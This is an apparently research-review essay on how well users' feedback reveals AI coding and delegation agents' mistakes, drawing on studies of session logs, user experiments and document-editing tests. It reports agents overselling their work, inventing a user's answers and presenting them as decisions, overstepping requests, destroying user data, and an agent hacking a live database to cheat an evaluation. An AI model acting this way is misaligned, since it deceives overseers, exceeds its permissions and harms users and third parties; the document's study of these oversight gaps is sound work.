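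Students who reviewed the agent's edits more carefully understood more. The seven who at some point accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who at some point let edits through by sending another request. But the careful reviewers had also done better on the skills quiz, and the groups are very small, so careful reviewing may not be why they understood more.

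The study has other limits. The participants were students working on a small game for course credit, and they used a 2025 model that current agents far outperform. Stronger agents might make fewer mistakes for users to miss, or might encourage users to review even less. The comprehension questions tested understanding, which is only a proxy for noticing errors. The sessions lasted about two hours, so the study doesn't show how developers push back in their own projects or how maintainers judge code that passes its tests.

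### Results without a comparison

Users can check a game against a list of requirements, but agents also do work that has no such list, such as negotiating a price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system, and nobody could intervene. Each participant had a $100 budget, and people later exchanged the actual goods.

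Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and told participants only at the end which version was real. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, less capable model. In these mixed versions, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. Across all four versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, the same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

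Participants barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku agents. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. These averages are weak evidence, since deals that were unfair in opposite directions can cancel out. But people's satisfaction with their deals was also similar, only about 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

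Users could see these outcomes in full, but when a task has no obvious standard, seeing the result may not be enough to know whether the agent did well. A seller whose broken bike went for $38 could see the price and find it believable, without knowing that another agent would have got $65. Users need no such comparison to know that a program shouldn't crash, or that an agent shouldn't buy its owner a snowboard identical to one he already has, as one did in the experiment.

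Comparing results doesn't necessarily solve the problem, though. In the survey, Anthropic showed participants what they had bought and sold in all four versions and asked them to rank the four bundles. Twenty-eight people had been represented by Opus in one of the mixed versions and by Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them ranked the Opus bundle higher, and 11 the Haiku bundle. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. The test was also too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus, since 20 of the 28 would have had to choose it for the result to reach the usual threshold for significance. And because participants ranked whole bundles, someone might reasonably have preferred getting the books they wanted to saving a few dollars.

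Votes on sites like the one Zhuo and colleagues built may be more sensitive to quality than the ratings that ordinary users leave. Voters there compare two programs side by side, so they can notice that one is slower to use or lacks a feature. A business owner who asks an agent to fix her invoices gets one result and has nothing to compare it with.

Anthropic found the weaker model's disadvantage by comparing prices for the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four versions of the market. It could do this because it had run the same market repeatedly and assigned the models at random. In an ordinary marketplace each used item sells once, so neither the seller nor the agent's maker would see what the item would have sold for with a different model.

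## Which mistakes do developers catch in real sessions with coding agents?

Researchers who run an experiment usually know which results are wrong. Nobody has a full list of the errors in ordinary work, but session logs show what developers object to in their own projects, where they bear the consequences of mistakes they miss. Programs such as SpecStory and Entire save a coding agent's conversations, commands and file edits in the project's repository, the shared store of its code and history, and some developers publish these logs. Developers object only to mistakes they notice, so the logs show which mistakes draw complaints, but not how many draw none.

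### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 20,574 published sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. A session is one conversation with an agent and can contain many runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and listed the episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. An episode counted only if the developer sent a message correcting the agent or complaining, so the study leaves out bad code that developers silently rewrote or never noticed was bad.

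GPT-5.4 then reviewed its own list of 29,896 episodes and removed nearly half. In many of the removed episodes, the developer had not complained about anything. In others, GPT-5.4 had flagged the agent for skipping a step that may have happened outside the log. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

The model sorted the episodes into seven kinds, shown below with real examples. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to several kinds. The last two columns separate agents built into a code editor, where developers tend to work closely with the agent, from command-line agents, which run in a text terminal and usually take on broader tasks.

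| Kind of failure | Example | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating a constraint | Turns a one-column database change into a full migration | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misreading intent | Adds endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Inaccurate self-report | Claims that a feature works when it crashes on first use | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
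| Faulty implementation | Writes a test that expects the wrong year | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Blames old settings for errors in the current code | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Overreach | Changes the slides when asked why one is in landscape | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Malformed command | Uses a symbol that the developer's terminal rejects | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The two most common kinds of mistake concern what the developer wanted, so developers can recognise them without running a test or understanding the code. A bug that appears only with unusual input is much harder to notice. The counts in the table therefore depend on both how often agents fail in each way and how easily developers notice. They don't show that agents break instructions twice as often as they write faulty code. Tang and colleagues also point out that developers usually have to tell an agent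 that it ignored an instruction, but may fix a small bug themselves without mentioning it.

Developers also caught many false self-reports, usually because something contradicted them right away. In one session, a developer asked the agent to recheck each item of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place. In the next message, the developer pasted in an error showing that the database lacked a column the feature needed. The requested check would have found this, but the developer found it by using the feature. Inaccurate self-reports and faulty implementations occurred in the same session 1.2 times as often as expected by chance, which is consistent with broken code exposing false reports. Developers would not complain about a false report if nobody tried out the work.

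### What happens after a complaint

In 91% of the episodes, the log doesn't show whether anyone fixed the problem, because developers report failures more readily than they confirm successes. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.5%, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The last figure is a poor measure of how often agents catch their own mistakes, because there was usually no episode to count when an agent ran a test, saw it fail and repaired the code before the developer complained.

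The missing resolutions are a problem for an agent maker that wants to learn from pushback. A complaint shows that the developer disliked the first attempt, but silence after the second attempt could mean that it was right, that the developer missed a mistake, or that the developer gave up.

Most of the failures did little harm. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. In 8.4%, the agent damaged the code or the project in a way that was easy to reverse, and in 11 episodes the damage was hard to reverse. In one of those, the agent's changes to a cloud service destroyed a project's user data, and the developer stopped another change that would have deleted it again. GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time, so these shares are approximate. They also cover only mistakes that someone caught. Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that the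 agents are safe, since developers were dealing with the mistakes before they could spread.

Complaints also clustered. When a session had at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% when the earlier session had none. Some projects may be harder for agents, but some developers may also complain more than others. If developers do differ in this way, a maker that compares complaint rates across groups of users will partly be comparing the users' habits.

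### Fewer complaints, but of a different kind

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of episodes fell by about eight per 1,000 user messages each month. Faulty implementations, wrong diagnoses and overreach made up a smaller share of episodes over time, while constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports made up a larger share.

The share of complaints about agents' false reports of their work can grow even as the number of such complaints falls. For example, if total complaints fall from 100 to 40 per 1,000 messages while the share about false reports rises from 20% to 30%, complaints about false reports fall from 20 to 12 per 1,000 messages.

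Tang and colleagues suggest that training may explain the shift. Agent makers can easily reward code that passes tests, but have more trouble measuring whether an agent followed a developer's instructions or reported its work honestly. Agents would then improve fastest on the failures that are easiest to score.

Another possible explanation is that command-line sessions became more common, because violated constraints and inaccurate self-reports make up a larger share of complaints there. The researchers tested this by calculating the trends separately for editor and command-line sessions. The share of constraint violations rose clearly in both. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant, so this part of the finding is less certain. The growth of command-line sessions may also explain some of the fall in the overall rate, which the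 researchers didn't calculate separately for the two types of session.

### Why command-line sessions contain fewer complaints

Editor sessions had 0.132 episodes per user message, and command-line sessions had 0.051. Command-line users, who delegated more, therefore complained less than half as often per message. Their agents may have made fewer mistakes, or the users may have noticed fewer. Suppose editor agents make 15 mistakes per 100 messages and their users catch 13. The log would contain five complaints per 100 command-line messages if those agents made six mistakes and users caught five, or if they also made 15 and users caught five.

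Multiplying the rates by the shares in the table gives a rough rate for each kind of failure. Complaints about faulty code are about a seventh as common in command-line sessions as in editor sessions (0.4 per 100 messages, compared with 3.0), while complaints about violated constraints are more than half as common (2.5, compared with 4.3). This could be because command-line users read less of the code but still notice when the agent ignores an instruction, or because command-line agents wrote better code. The command-line sessions came mostly from later in the period, and most used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while most of the editor sessions with a recorded agent used Cursor. The tasks also differed. When Tang and colleagues compared only sessions saved by SpecStory, the differences in the shares were smaller but in the same direction.

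Damage in command-line sessions was also more likely to extend beyond the code itself, for example to a live website, the project's version history or an outside service. This happened in 41% of damaging episodes in command-line sessions and 16% of those in editor sessions. The published shares imply about 21 such episodes per 1,000 command-line sessions and 13 per 1,000 editor sessions. Command-line sessions are longer, which may explain part of the difference. But a low complaint rate doesn't show that delegating is safer, because an agent that can deploy a website can make mistakes that an agent confined to suggesting edits can't.

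Some of this damage is also easy to notice. If an agent publishes the wrong page, anyone who visits the site can see it. Command-line users may therefore catch a large share of the mistakes that reach the outside world but a small share of those that stay in the code. Confirming this would require an independent check of the work in addition to the logs.

### When the agent writes nearly all the code

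*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a check, because it compares what developers did with the results of a security scan. Its growing dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions that developers chose to publish through Entire, most of them with Claude Code. The first release, in April 2026, reported that users push back in 41% of turns and that 44% of the agents' code survives, and others still quote these figures. The September 2026 version reports 46% and 59%. Between the two versions, the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707 and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the increase in surviving code may reflect different users and agents as much as better ones.

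The 46% figure is about nine times the rate of episodes that Tang and colleagues found in command-line sessions, some of which came from the first release of the same dataset. The difference is mainly due to how Baumann and colleagues define pushback. They count every message that corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a failure, so one problem can produce several pushbacks. They also count changes of mind, such as a developer deciding "on second thought" to skip the tests. A small language model labelled the messages, and it agreed with human experts 79% of the time on the simple question of whether a message was pushback. If a maker treated all this pushback as evidence of errors, it would penalise agents when users changed their minds.

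The rate also varies with the type of work. In requests about the visible part of an application, such as its layout and buttons, 74% of messages were pushback. This was one of the two highest rates among the 20 topics the researchers identified. It fits the argument that visible results expose mistakes, but users may also change their minds about how an interface should look once they see it, and those messages count as pushback too.

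The researchers divided the sessions by who wrote the code that the developer finally committed, meaning saved to the project's history.

| | Human wrote all committed code | Human and agent both wrote some | Agent wrote 99% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Pushback rate | about 46% | about 46% | about 46% |
| Agent's lines that reached the commit | not applicable | 55.9% | 65.0% |
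| Security flaws introduced per 1,000 committed lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

To find security flaws, Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, on each project before and after every commit, and counted the warnings that appeared only afterwards. These warnings are not confirmed vulnerabilities. A third of them are about letting a project's automated jobs load outside code by a label that the code's owner can later point at different code. The rest include more direct dangers, such as letting a stranger's input run as a command.

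Developers kept more of the agent's code in the sessions where the committed code had the most security warnings. This suggests that keeping code is poor evidence that it is secure, but it doesn't show that developers prefer insecure code or were less careful. Part of the difference in what they kept follows from how the researchers defined the groups. A session counts as shared work if the developer rewrites 30 of the agent's 100 lines but as agent-written if the developer accepts all 100, so many of the developers who rewrote the agent's code are in the shared group. The groups may also differ in their tasks, and someone building a quick prototype may reasonably care less about security.

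The constant pushback rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. Agent-written code contains only 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, so the overall pushback rate would hardly have moved even if developers had objected to every one. Measuring the correctness gap for security flaws would require comparing how often developers rejected flawed and sound code, but the researchers scanned only the projects' saved states, which exclude code that developers threw away before committing.

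The dataset's success ratings can't fill this gap either, because they partly reflect user feedback. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each conversation and rated the session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. Its instructions were to consider whether the code seemed correct, whether the user seemed satisfied, and how the session ended. If a developer thanked the agent for faulty code and moved on, the rating would probably be high.

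The dataset also leaves out some of the strongest negative feedback, because when a developer abandons an agent's work and commits nothing, the log may never be published. The average success score is 73, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that if another 20% of all sessions had failed in this way and scored zero, the average would be 59.

Most logged turns were also short, with a median of about 20 seconds from the user's message to the end of the agent's reply. Only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than 55 minutes. The pushback figures therefore mostly describe developers who exchange messages with an agent at least every few minutes, and they give little evidence of how people react to a run that lasts all afternoon. A separate analysis by Transluce, a research organisation, found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

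Developers pushed back on agents at a roughly constant rate between January and September 2026, even though the agents improved considerably. Developers may have given better agents harder tasks, or much of their pushback may be ordinary steering that any agent would receive. Either way, an agent maker that tracked only this rate would have missed much of the improvement.

### How developers check an agent's work

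Logs contain what developers typed but usually not what they read, so Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor, an editor with a built-in agent. The developers used it on 33 open issues (reported bugs or requested features) in projects they had worked on before. They shared a screen with a researcher for about an hour and said aloud what they were thinking.

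The developers followed the agent's steps live for 84% of their requests, and for 23% of all requests that was the only checking they did. When the agent changed code, they read the changed lines 67% of the time and the agent's explanation 31%. They also tested or debugged the code by hand on 21 of the 33 issues. Most of them had never used such an agent, and all of them knew that someone was watching, so developers who work alone probably check less, especially once the novelty wears off.

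The developers rejected only 10% of the agent's code changes, but 52% of their requests for code asked the agent to revise something it had already written. They tended to accept flawed code and then ask for repairs. A maker that treated accepted changes as correct would have misjudged the code in many of these sessions, and would have learned more from the developers' next messages.

Developers were satisfied with the result on 16 of the 29 issues that they didn't drop for outside reasons. They resolved all five bugs that affected only the user interface, where they could check a fix by looking at the screen, but only five of the 13 other bugs. Interface bugs may have been easier to fix, and the samples are tiny. Developers who split an issue into smaller requests succeeded on 83% of issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue at once. Smaller requests let them catch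 a mistake before the agent built on it, but meant more work for the developer. All these figures measure whether developers were satisfied, so a fix with an error they missed would count as a success.

In a study by Kumar and colleagues, one developer lost confidence in the agent because it would undo any change he called wrong. Tang and colleagues found that most visible fixes followed pushback, but an agent that gives in to every objection will seem to confirm the mistaken ones too. Kumar and colleagues ran their study in early 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now far out of date, and newer models may disagree more often.

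### How checking changes with experience

Anthropic runs Claude Code, so it can follow the same people over time. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

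Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, the extra interruptions partly replace refusals that new users would have made at the approval stage, and they don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes overall. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. The people who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who kept using the product, and they may have supervised it differently from the start.

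Only some interruptions are responses to mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. A company that makes coding agents could learn from the first group, but it would have to separate it from the others. Interruptions also happen while the agent is working, so they can't reveal mistakes that users discover only when using the finished program.

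*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found that most felt agents reduced their workload, but many still considered supervising them mentally demanding. The developers stepped in mainly to keep the agent in line with what they intended. This agrees with the logs, where developers most often complained that the agent had violated constraints or misread their intentions.

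The approvals themselves carried little information. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, which the company considers a sign that manual review can become a habit. The company has since made a mode with less manual approval the default on several of its plans, and says that this mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure in its own tests. If users approve nearly everything, a maker loses little feedback when it stops asking them. But the new default also makes it easier to leave an agent running for hours, and people who do that can't watch its steps live, which the developers in Kumar and colleagues' study did for most of their requests. More of their feedback will depend on what they notice in the finished work.

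## Which mistakes stay hidden when an agent works through many steps?

Session logs show the mistakes that developers objected to, but finding the others requires a check that doesn't depend on the user's reaction. Researchers have had AI models reread finished conversations, planted faults in an agent's work to see who notices, and compared documents before and after long chains of edits.

### Failures that drew no complaint

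The largest check of this kind covers chat assistants. Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English-language conversations in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. People had these conversations with ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, only replied in text, so the results may not apply to agents.

Potts and Sudhof had three newer AI models tag each conversation for signs of trouble, such as a factual error, unjustified confidence or a user correcting the assistant. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the list of tags, without the conversation, and judged whether the assistant had failed. It called a failure visible if the user reacted, for example by complaining or repeating the request, invisible if the user didn't, and mixed if the user objected to some problems but missed others.

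By this measure, 63% of the conversations failed. Of the failures, 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed, so users reacted to a problem in 21% of failed conversations. That 21% estimates the first term of the correctness gap, the chance of a negative reaction to wrong work. The gap subtracts the rate of complaints about good answers, which the study doesn't give, so it was at most 0.21 in these conversations.

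However, an invisible failure is one the maker can't see, though the user may have noticed it. In the most common kind, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, the user stops replying although the assistant hasn't met their need. Some of these users probably noticed that the answer was useless and left. The next two kinds are closer to errors hidden from the user. In a silent mismatch, the assistant gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant. In a confidence trap, it states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. Each of these three kinds was more common than all the visible failures combined.

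The 79% also depends on how one counts silence. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent one message and got one reply, so there was no later message that could contain a complaint. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. That figure may be too low for users in general, since people often write again because the first answer was wrong.

The rates are best read as rough estimates, because AI models made the judgments and nobody checked them against human labels on a large scale. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of their verdicts when both worked from the list of tags, compared with 86% when they read the conversations, but two judges reading the same list will tend to agree even if the list is wrong. Agreement on whether a reply contained a factual error was only moderate (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

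Potts and Sudhof tested whether the pattern would hold for better models by having four newer models answer 2,000 of the one-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is encouraging. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but we can learn little from this because no user saw the new answers, and without a second message a failure could hardly become visible.

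In this rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more than the request called for in 28% of its answers, up from 17% in the originals. This result does matter for agents, because somebody has to check any extra changes they make, while extra paragraphs in a chat take the user only a little time to read.

The conversations also give some support to the argument that users complain more when they can check the results. Among the ten most common topics, visible failures were most overrepresented in software development, while silent mismatches clustered in creative writing. Potts and Sudhof point out that code is easy to verify and that many of the people asking about it are experts, who may also be more willing to object.

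### Five reasons for silence

A user's feedback can fail to reflect an agent's mistake for at least five reasons. The table illustrates them with the agent that repaired the small firm's invoices. Several of these reasons may apply to the same mistake.

| Why the owner doesn't object | Example | What would reveal the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves no visible trace | The new code miscalculates the due date only in leap years | A test written by someone who thought of leap years |
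| It leaves a trace that nobody reads | Line 140 of the log shows that the agent skipped a file it couldn't open | A short list of what the agent left undone |
| The agent's self-report is misleading | The report claims that all tests passed, but the agent never ran them | Output taken directly from the testing program |
| The effect comes late | Payment reminders go out on the wrong day three weeks afterwards | A record linking the later complaint to the run |
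| The effect falls on someone else | One customer receives another customer's invoice | A way for that customer to reach the agent's maker |

### When the work looks fine

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested directly how much a visible trace matters. They had 36 people do Python programming tasks with a coding agent. On some tasks the agent's code was correct, on some it had a defect that the automatic checks caught, and on the rest it had a defect that they missed. Each participant worked with all three kinds of result, so differences in skill between groups don't affect the comparison.

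Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed. They often missed the silent defects, and often with high confidence. Laziness was not the only reason. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it, much like the participants in Ferdowsi and colleagues' experiment who ran the letter-pair program and overlooked the tie.

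The same users would therefore give an agent's maker good feedback about one class of mistake and nearly worthless feedback about another. Because the researchers chose which defects to include, we can't infer from the experiment how large each class is in practice.

Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they accepted its work without much thought. The interviewees checked less when the stakes were low, they were in a hurry or the AI had recently done well. One said they didn't go through much of what an agent does "unless it is not working". Another said they started checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

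If that is typical, catching one error affects how hard people look for the next. Users of an agent that often crashes stay alert and may find some of its subtler mistakes too. When a better agent rarely fails visibly, users relax, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes may go unreported. The interviews are too few to establish this, and it was unclear whether the renewed attention lasted beyond the immediate failure.

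### Evidence that nobody reads

Other mistakes leave evidence, but in places where users seldom look. The sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected contain about 229,000 user messages and two million agent actions, or roughly nine actions per message. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent also handed at least one task to a subagent, a second agent with its own transcript. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they supervised agents by spot-checking and using rules of thumb, and an observation of four engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on.

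The study in which someone ordered unwanted garlic puffs gives an idea of how often errors get through. Participants could watch the agent's browser live, read its log and look at screenshots. Even so, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that the person and the agent together got these results:

| Task | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
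| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The order of the tasks fits the exposure argument. Users can see what is in a cart, but they can't tell from a list which recipes are missing, or from a sum of money whether it is right. In most of the faulty recipe lists, the agent had failed to scroll down to the site's appetizer section, even though the section's heading was visible on the screen. But the tasks also differed in difficulty, and users have more errors to miss when the agent makes more of them. The figures count wrong outcomes, including at least one where the participant noticed the error and decided it was acceptable, so they aren't pure rates of human oversight failure.

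Involving people in planning, instead of asking them to read a log afterwards, may not help them judge an agent's work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes an experiment in which an assistant wrote step-by-step plans for everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or making a currency transaction. Users edited the plans, and the assistant then carried them out in a simulated environment. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' summary, involvement in planning didn't help users trust the agent appropriately, that is, accept its correct work and reject its errors. A plausible reason is that a plan contains only what the agent intends to do. Approving a sensible plan doesn't show users whether the agent will type in the right amount, and it may make them feel partly responsible for the result. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, so the experiment is better evidence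 about people than about agents.

Changing how people supervise agents can still help, though perhaps not by making people more observant. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users were exposed to more than it affected their ability to correct them.

On the web, the evidence may also be gone by the time a user checks the agent's work. *HANSEL* (2026), which presents a system for checking the work of web agents, notes that a source link may not preserve the page as the agent saw it. If an agent books the cheapest flight it found at noon, a user who opens the link at six may see different prices and be unable to tell whether the agent chose badly. *HANSEL* also argues that the usual tools treat checking as passive reading, with users having to get through logs,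 screenshots and explanations.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesigned interface made users faster but no more accurate. Wang and colleagues found more promise in checks that don't rely on the user. In the failed runs they studied, the controls that reached the most mistakes were judges independent of the agent and new checks of the system's actual state, such as querying the database the agent claimed to have updated. They also cite evidence that a checker adds little if it has only the same information as the agent. This also applies to users who read only the agent's log, since they know only what the agent recorded.

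### False reports of success

Users who skip the log usually read the closing report. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines how often such reports mislead. It defines overselling as leading a reasonable user to believe the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the evidence in the transcript supports, when the agent could easily have given an accurate account. For example, an agent oversells its work if it writes "all tests pass" without having run them. The definition doesn't cover missing a bug that nobody could have known about.

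Transluce used Claude Opus 5 to apply this definition to each session, then GPT-5.6 Sol to generate a counterargument to every verdict that a case was severe. In SWE-chat, the dataset that Baumann and colleagues built, the severe rate was 1.8%, or about 86 of 4,788 sessions. It covers only cases where the deception was blatant or persistent, or where the consequences were serious, such as putting untested code into live use. In Transluce's own use of coding agents, the rate was 0.1%, or about four of 3,627 sessions. The two groups of sessions differ in their users, tasks and models, so the difference in rates can't be attributed to any one of these.

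In one severe case, a planning tool was supposed to ask the user questions and record the answers, but it was broken and returned nothing all sixteen times. The agent invented an answer to each question, saved the answers in a file for other agents to follow, and presented them as the user's decisions. The user noticed at once and was confused about where the answers had come from.

Transluce's judge classed a milder case as a close call. An agent listed a new menu link under "verified working" although the page required a login and the agent had never seen it. The user could check this claim by glancing at the menu. Users are much less likely to contradict claims about things they don't normally look at, such as whether tests ran.

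Tang and colleagues' figures work out to about 18 user complaints about inaccurate self-reports per 100 sessions, but this can't be compared directly with Transluce's 1.8%. Tang and colleagues' count includes minor cases, and one session can contain several complaints. Transluce counted sessions rather than complaints and included only severe cases. It also included cases that users had caught, so 1.8% is not the share of sessions with a false report that users missed. Measuring that would require counting all the misleading reports in a set of sessions and the share of them that users objected to.

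Transluce probably undercounted even severe cases, because its judge had to prove each one from the transcript without seeing the full code. The judge also had more trouble with omissions, such as when an agent calls a pull request ready to merge without mentioning that it never started a required review. Catching an omission means checking the whole transcript for something that isn't there. A user who reads only the final report has the same difficulty and less information. Transluce based the measurement on researcher Ryan Greenblatt's account of agents that seek to look successful.

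### Damage that builds up over many edits

Coding agents can at least run their code. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested what happens to other kinds of document, including recipes, accounts and sheet music, when a model edits them repeatedly. The study used real documents from 52 professional fields and no human users.

An edited document usually has no answer key, so Laban and colleagues paired every instruction with another that undoes it. For example, the model splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and in a new session merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. They chained ten of these round trips, for 20 instructions in all, and scored how much of the original content survived. They wrote a separate scoring program for each field, so that rewriting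 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot.

| Model | Content intact after 2 instructions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

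The losses slowed but didn't stop. When the researchers extended the chain to 100 instructions, GPT-5.4 ended with less than 60% of the content intact. Longer documents also lost more of their content. After 20 instructions, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9% in documents ten times as long.

Most of the damage came in a few large losses rather than gradually. The last column of the table counts runs that lost at least ten percentage points in a single round trip. Such losses account for about 80% of all the damage, and between them the models often preserved the document almost perfectly. Among the Gemini 3.1 Pro runs that suffered a large loss, 57% had none in the first six instructions, so a user who carefully checked only the first few edits would have missed the large loss in most of those runs.

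The damage also became harder to notice as models improved. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Anyone would notice that a recipe was missing half its ingredients, but they might not notice the wrong amount of butter until they baked it.

Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it without loss. Faults in code are also easier to find than faults in other documents, because users can run it. So the models did most of their damage in the fields where users have the fewest ways to discover it. Evidence from coding sessions may therefore make both agents and their users look better than they are elsewhere.

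Ordinary work differs from Laban and colleagues' stress test in some ways that favour the user. People read documents between edits, keep old copies, and rarely ask for 20 sweeping reorganisations in a row. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that products in use can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools, and that the study did not measure task completion or user satisfaction. The researchers gave some models basic tools, which made the results slightly worse, but commercial agents are more elaborate. Newer models are probably better too, since the best score from an OpenAI model rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months.

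The experiment therefore shows how much damage users could miss, not how much they do miss. But in one respect, damage is harder for real users to find than it was for the researchers. A scoring program could compare the final document with the original because the two were supposed to match. When someone asks for real changes, a comparison shows every intended change along with the few unwanted ones.

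### Harm to people who give no feedback

Users could in principle discover every mistake described so far, given better checks, more time or a more honest report. But they may never see harm to third parties, however carefully they supervise. If the invoice agent sends one customer's invoice to another, the owner sees that the invoices have gone out but may not learn that one went to the wrong customer. The security warnings that Baumann and colleagues found in agent-written code are partly an example of this, since an attacker who exploits such a flaw may steal the data of people who never used the agent.

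The correctness gap for this kind of harm can easily be negative. Suppose an agent collects the firm's unpaid bills, and in some runs it emails every debtor five times a day. The debtors hate this but pay sooner, so the owner complains after 5% of those runs, compared with 10% of the runs in which the agent is polite. If harassment counts as wrong work, the gap is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, and training on her reactions would teach the agent to harass people.

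Feedback about such harm has to come from the victims, and it takes more steps than a user's complaint. The victim has to notice the harm, suspect that an AI agent caused it, and find out whose agent it was. The customer with the wrong invoice can notice the error but would naturally blame the firm, and the agent's maker would hear of it only if the owner passed the complaint on.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* mentions an extreme case in which an internal OpenAI agent hacked the live database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on an evaluation. The agent wasn't working for a customer, so no user feedback could have revealed the attack.

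OpenAI was running the agent itself and presumably had its log. But if an agent does something similar on a customer's computer, its developer may have no log to search, and the customer may be pleased with the result.

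## Do passing tests and merged code show that the work was right?

If visible results make feedback more sensitive to correctness, the effect should be strongest in software, which offers more checks than most other kinds of work. A developer can run code, test it, and see whether a project's maintainers accept it, and a company can record all of this without asking anyone for a rating.

### What a test checks

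For the invoice program, an automated test might create an invoice dated 1 March for a customer with 30 days to pay and check that it falls due on 31 March. If the program gives any other date, the test fails within seconds. The test doesn't check due dates for customers with 60 days to pay, or the reminder emails. It would also pass if the agent had copied the date calculation into a second file, even though someone might later change one copy and forget the other. If the test's author misunderstood the payment terms, the test will pass only if the program makes the same mistake.

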